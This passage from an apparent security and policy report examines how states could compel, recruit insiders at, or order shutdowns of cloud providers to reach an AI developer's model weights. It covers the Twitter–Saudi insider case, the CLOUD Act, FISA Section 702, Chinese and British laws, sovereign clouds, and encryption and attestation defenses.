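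A state can recruit an insider covertly without relying on a law. It can pay more than most criminals, wait for years, and offer the insider somewhere to flee. The provider needs the same defenses it would use against any determined thief, plus a confidential contact for staff who want to report a recruitment attempt.

### The Twitter employees recruited for Saudi Arabia

The best-known case of a state recruiting a technology company's staff happened at Twitter in 2014 and 2015. Ahmad Abouammo, who managed media partnerships in the Middle East, gave a Saudi official confidential information about dissidents who used the platform. The official wired him $300,000, according to *SCOTUS* (2026), a case note for US public defenders.

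His colleague Ali Alzabarah had a job much closer to a cloud operator's. He was an engineer who kept Twitter running and had no need to see users' data, but prosecutors said he looked up more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. Saudi law enforcement had sent Twitter official emergency requests about at least 33 of them, so the state was seeking the same people's data both openly and covertly. A provider that receives a government request about a customer should therefore check whether any of its staff have recently opened that customer's data.

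Twitter confronted Alzabarah in December 2015, suspended him and took his laptop. The next day he flew to Saudi Arabia, where prosecutors could not reach him.

FBI agents interviewed Abouammo at his home in Seattle in October 2018. While they waited, he fabricated an invoice to make the payment look like a consulting fee and emailed it to them, according to the Federalist Society's summary of the case. In 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, money laundering, falsifying the invoice and other charges. On June 11, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously decided that prosecutors had brought the invoice charge in the wrong place, as Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026) reports. The court's judgment in *Abouammo v. United States* (2026) sent the case back to the appeals court. The ruling did not address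 whether he had worked for Saudi Arabia.

An engineer at Twitter, a social network, could apparently open thousands of accounts without needing a reason. Software that matched each lookup to a ticket would probably have caught Alzabarah early. The case shows that states recruit employees with this kind of access, but it is little evidence of how well recruitment would work against tighter controls.

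### The US CLOUD Act

In 2016 a US appeals court held that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails it had stored in Ireland. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States (U.S. Code, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*). Storing data in Frankfurt therefore does not by itself protect an American provider's customers from US disclosure demands.

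According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), a warrant for content under the act requires a judge to find probable cause that a specific crime has occurred and that the account holds evidence of it. Investigators who suspected the AI developer of training its model on stolen trade secrets might get a warrant for the weights, but they couldn't lawfully get one just because an agency wanted a copy. The law underlying the act covers files that a provider stores or processes for a customer who sent them electronically. Uploaded weights seem to fit, although Congress wrote that part in 1986 with messages and business records in mind.

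Foreign ownership doesn't guarantee immunity either. US courts can have jurisdiction over a foreign provider that does enough business in the United States, depending on the facts. The Department of Justice also lists 16 countries, including France, Ireland and the United Kingdom, that claim similar powers over data stored abroad.

A provider can challenge an order that conflicts with another country's law. It has 14 days to file a special motion if it reasonably believes that the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, and that disclosure would risk breaking the other country's law. The court weighs both countries' interests and the penalties the provider or its employees might face. Until the court decides, the provider must preserve the data but can usually withhold it. This motion is available only if the other country has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United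 States, as Britain and Australia do. Otherwise, the provider has to rely on comity, the courts' older practice of giving weight to foreign law.

The developer may not know about a demand for its data, because a government with a warrant doesn't have to notify the customer. Under the U.S. Code, a court can also forbid the provider to tell anyone, for as long as the court considers appropriate, if notice would endanger someone, lead to the destruction of evidence or seriously jeopardize an investigation. Even before getting a warrant, officials can require the provider to preserve data for 90 days and can extend that by another 90. This could create a copy of the weights that the developer hasn't accounted for.

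### Section 702 of FISA

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) serves intelligence agencies rather than criminal investigators. A secret court approves the procedures for up to a year, and the government then directs providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. US intelligence officials estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). An American AI developer can't be a target, but a European one could be. No public evidence shows whether the government has used Section 702 to obtain model weights.

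The U.S. Code's *Definitions* counts as providers both cloud companies and any "officer, employee, custodian, or agent" of a covered company. Under that wording, the government could direct an engineer rather than her employer. There is no well-known example of this, but laws that can apply to individual staff are not limited to authoritarian states.

In 2024 Congress extended the list to any other service provider with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, but excluded hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants. Cloud providers were already on the list, so the change matters mainly for companies that work with them, such as the landlord of a data center.

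The Senate Intelligence Committee wrote in the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (Congressional Record, 2024) that Congress meant to cover only one type of company that the secret court had ruled outside the old definition, and that the number of such companies was "extremely small". In *RISAA's Surveillance Expansion*, the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, argues that the wording would let the government compel a vast range of businesses. The committee's assurance is useful evidence of what Congress intended, but it isn't in the statutory definition, and a later administration might read the definition more broadly.

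Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026 and lapsed on June 12 after a short extension, but orders already in force remained in effect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved new certifications on March 17, so collection can continue until March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that providers keep their legal immunity and can still challenge directives, and that the court can still punish them for disobeying. Yahoo refused to comply during a similar gap between laws in 2008, and the court ordered it to, according to the Brennan Center.

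Congress was still arguing about renewal in late November. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that senior Democrats wanted to renew the law before the new Congress arrived, while Senator Ron Wyden and others demanded reforms such as a warrant requirement. The warrant requirement advocacy groups have asked for would protect Americans' communications, so it wouldn't help a European developer. If Congress doesn't renew the law, the government will generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

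### China and the United Kingdom

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. People who obstruct the agencies can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted if their conduct is a crime. The law requires agencies to respect people's lawful rights and allows complaints about abuses, but it doesn't provide for an independent court to review a request before someone has to comply.

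Because the law covers individual citizens, a Chinese agency can approach an engineer without going through her employer. This made Microsoft's use of engineers in China on the Pentagon's cloud so risky. Some scholars doubt that the law adds much, since Chinese agencies could pressure people without it. Either way, a provider should plan for this pressure when deciding what an engineer in Shanghai may access.

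Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister issue a technical capability notice, which requires a telecommunications operator to build and maintain the means to carry out future warrants. The term "telecommunications operator" is broad enough to cover many cloud services. The required work can include removing encryption that the operator applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and officials still need separate authority to collect any data. A notice can apply to a company outside Britain, and the recipient may not reveal it without permission. The recipient can ask for a review, but under a 2024 amendment it may not make changes during the review that would reduce the government's existing access.

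Apple is the best-known example. In February 2025 newspapers reported that it had received a notice demanding access to encrypted iCloud data. Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new British users and challenged the demand before a tribunal. In October 2025 the press reported a second notice, this time limited to British users' data.

### What published figures can show

AWS says that since it began reporting the figure in 2020, no request has led it to give the US government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. Microsoft also reports few disclosures about business customers. These figures suggest that such orders are rare, which is reassuring for an ordinary company. They are less reassuring for an AI developer whose model weights would interest an intelligence service much more than most companies' files would.

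Secrecy rules also limit what the figures can include. US law generally lets companies publish the number of national security orders they receive only in broad bands, such as 0 to 499, and only after a delay. A customer should therefore ask whether a reported zero covers those orders. The figures may omit British notices altogether.

In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. He said he could not, but added that this had never happened and that Microsoft contests requests it considers unfounded. His answer fairly summarizes the legal position of any American provider, whatever its record.

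### Clouds that limit foreign control

A sovereign cloud restricts its location, staff or ownership to limit foreign control. The versions on offer in Europe differ a great deal.

| | Microsoft's Data Guardian | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Partner-run cloud with SecNumCloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | Microsoft engineers anywhere, with an operator in Europe supervising remote access | AWS staff living in the EU | The partner's own staff |
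| **Ownership** | Microsoft | German companies that Amazon owns | A company based in the EU, with limits on outside shareholders |
| **Keys** | A separate option lets customers keep keys in their own hardware | Customers choose, service by service | The partner or the customer |
| **Software updates** | Microsoft writes and installs them | AWS writes them; staff in the EU have a copy of the source code | The American supplier writes them; the partner installs them |

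Microsoft has described Data Guardian in two ways. In *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations*, from June 2025, it promised that European residents would approve access. Later that year, it described an operator in the EU who could monitor access and "if necessary, halt" it. The customer should find out which version it would get, because an operator who can only halt access might do so after someone has already copied a file. The operator also needs the technical knowledge that many of the Pentagon's digital escorts lacked. Neither description covers software updates.

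The AWS European Sovereign Cloud opened in Germany in January 2026. AWS built it to keep running even if it loses its connection to the rest of the world. Its staff are subject to European law and might refuse an order from the United States. But Amazon still owns the companies that run it, so a US court might find that Amazon controls the data and hold the parent company responsible.

EU law gives cloud providers some grounds for refusing foreign governments' demands for data. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required providers to take measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU if that access would conflict with EU law or a member state's law. Model weights would probably count as non-personal data. A provider that received a US order conflicting with these laws would have to persuade a US court not to enforce it, or else break either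 US or European law.

SecNumCloud, a qualification from France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, goes further by requiring the provider to have its headquarters in the EU. Shareholders from outside the EU may own at most 24 percent each and 39 percent together. S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software and is controlled by the French defense group Thales, qualified in December 2025. Microsoft said in late 2025 that Bleu, which belongs to Orange and Capgemini and runs Microsoft's software, was "designed to meet" the requirements. That doesn't mean Bleu had qualified, so a customer should check ANSSI's list.

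These companies are harder for the US government to compel, but they still install American software. A partner can quarantine and test each update before installing it. Testing will catch many faults, but probably not a well-hidden backdoor in millions of lines of code that the partner didn't write.

Critics tend to regard all the American offers as inadequate. Computing's *Microsoft has announced new 'sovereign cloud' services* cites two who sell alternatives. Benjamin Schilz, who runs the European software company Wire, argues that Microsoft could insert backdoors because its source code isn't open. He also says the US government can force American companies to carry out surveillance or cut off service. Mark Boost, of the British cloud company Civo, says customers can't depend on American providers for full privacy while the CLOUD Act remains in force.

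The critics' main point is that an American company can't promise to disobey a valid order. AWS replies that the CLOUD Act gives the government no automatic access, that it also applies to European providers operating in the United States, and that customers can use encryption. All three points are right, and they show that an order is unlikely and that the customer can limit its effect, but they don't contradict the critics.

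### An order for the weights

The effect of an order on the AI developer depends mostly on who can decrypt the weights.

| Arrangement | What the provider could hand over | What could still expose the plain weights |
|---|---|---|
| The provider holds the key | The plain weights | Nothing more is necessary |
| External key, with the provider's storage service decrypting the file | The encrypted file | An order to the developer; data keys or weights already in a running machine's memory |
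| The developer encrypts the file before upload and releases its key only to attested hardware | The encrypted file | An order to the developer; changed software that the developer approves; an attack on the chip |

If the provider holds the key, its staff can decrypt the file and give it to the government without the developer's help. Under a secrecy order, they can also do this without the developer's knowledge.

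If the encryption key is held outside the provider, the provider can truthfully say that it can't decrypt the stored file on its own. According to JD Supra's summary, the Justice Department holds that the CLOUD Act creates no new authority to make providers decrypt data. But if the provider's engineers can log in to the hosts that serve the model, the government may argue that the unencrypted weights in memory are within the provider's control.

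The simplest next step for the government is to order the developer to hand over the weights or the key. Justice Department guidance from 2017 encourages prosecutors to go to a business first when that is practical and wouldn't harm the investigation. A California developer with an external key is still subject to US orders, though it is more likely to know about an order and be able to fight it. A French developer with its key system in France gains more if the people who can release the key also work outside the reach of US courts.

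Attested hardware prevents the provider from reading data in memory as long as the chip and the approved software are sound. The provider then has nothing readable to hand over unless it changes the system.

### Orders to change the software

A government could order a cloud provider to change its software. The provider might have to add a command that reads a virtual machine's memory, or release a version of its storage service that keeps a copy of one customer's files. Code review and checks that block unreviewed programs wouldn't stop this, because management would instruct the reviewers to approve the change.

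British notices are the clearest legal basis for such an order, since their purpose is to make companies build capabilities. US law is less settled. In 2016 a court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI withdrew after finding another way in, so no higher court decided the question. Section 702 lets the government demand "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for its collection, but published rulings don't settle whether that includes writing new code.

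Attestation lets the developer refuse the changed software, unless the developer automatically approves whatever the provider signs. Even careful inspection may miss a backdoor disguised as an ordinary bug, and the developer can't inspect most chip firmware. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, so a French-owned cloud that uses their chips still depends on firmware that the United States might order those companies to change.

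Publishing every version of the software makes it much harder to secretly change it for one customer. Apple does this for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run some of its AI features. It records the measurements of its production software in a public, tamper-evident log, and users' devices send data only to servers running software in that log. A government would then have to get the altered version into the log, where outside researchers could examine it. A cloud provider could adopt the same design for its hypervisor and firmware.

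### Orders to stop the service

None of these protections for keys and memory prevents a government from ordering a shutdown. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft says it never suspended its services to the court. That July, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned it. Microsoft restored the service within days, after Nayara went to court. European rules can therefore also interrupt a service, even for a customer outside Europe.

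Microsoft has promised to contest any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. AWS keeps a copy of its source code in the EU for a similar purpose. With the code, local staff could keep existing machines running for a while, but they would find it much harder to write security fixes for a system that thousands of engineers normally maintain, or to replace accelerators if export controls stopped deliveries.

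A customer can also run the provider's software in its own building. Microsoft said in late 2025 that Azure Local could run without a connection to Microsoft from early 2026, and that it supported hundreds of servers. Hundreds of servers may be enough to serve a modest model, but they are far too few for a training job that needs 16,000 accelerators.

The AI developer should keep a second encrypted copy of its weights with a provider that answers to a different government, and hold the encryption key itself. Storing a 2-terabyte model costs around $40 a month, at about two cents per gigabyte. The second copy does give thieves another target. Finding thousands of spare accelerators during a crisis would be much harder than storing the file, so the developer needs to reserve enough in advance to run a reduced service. It also needs to practice switching over while the first provider is still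 working.
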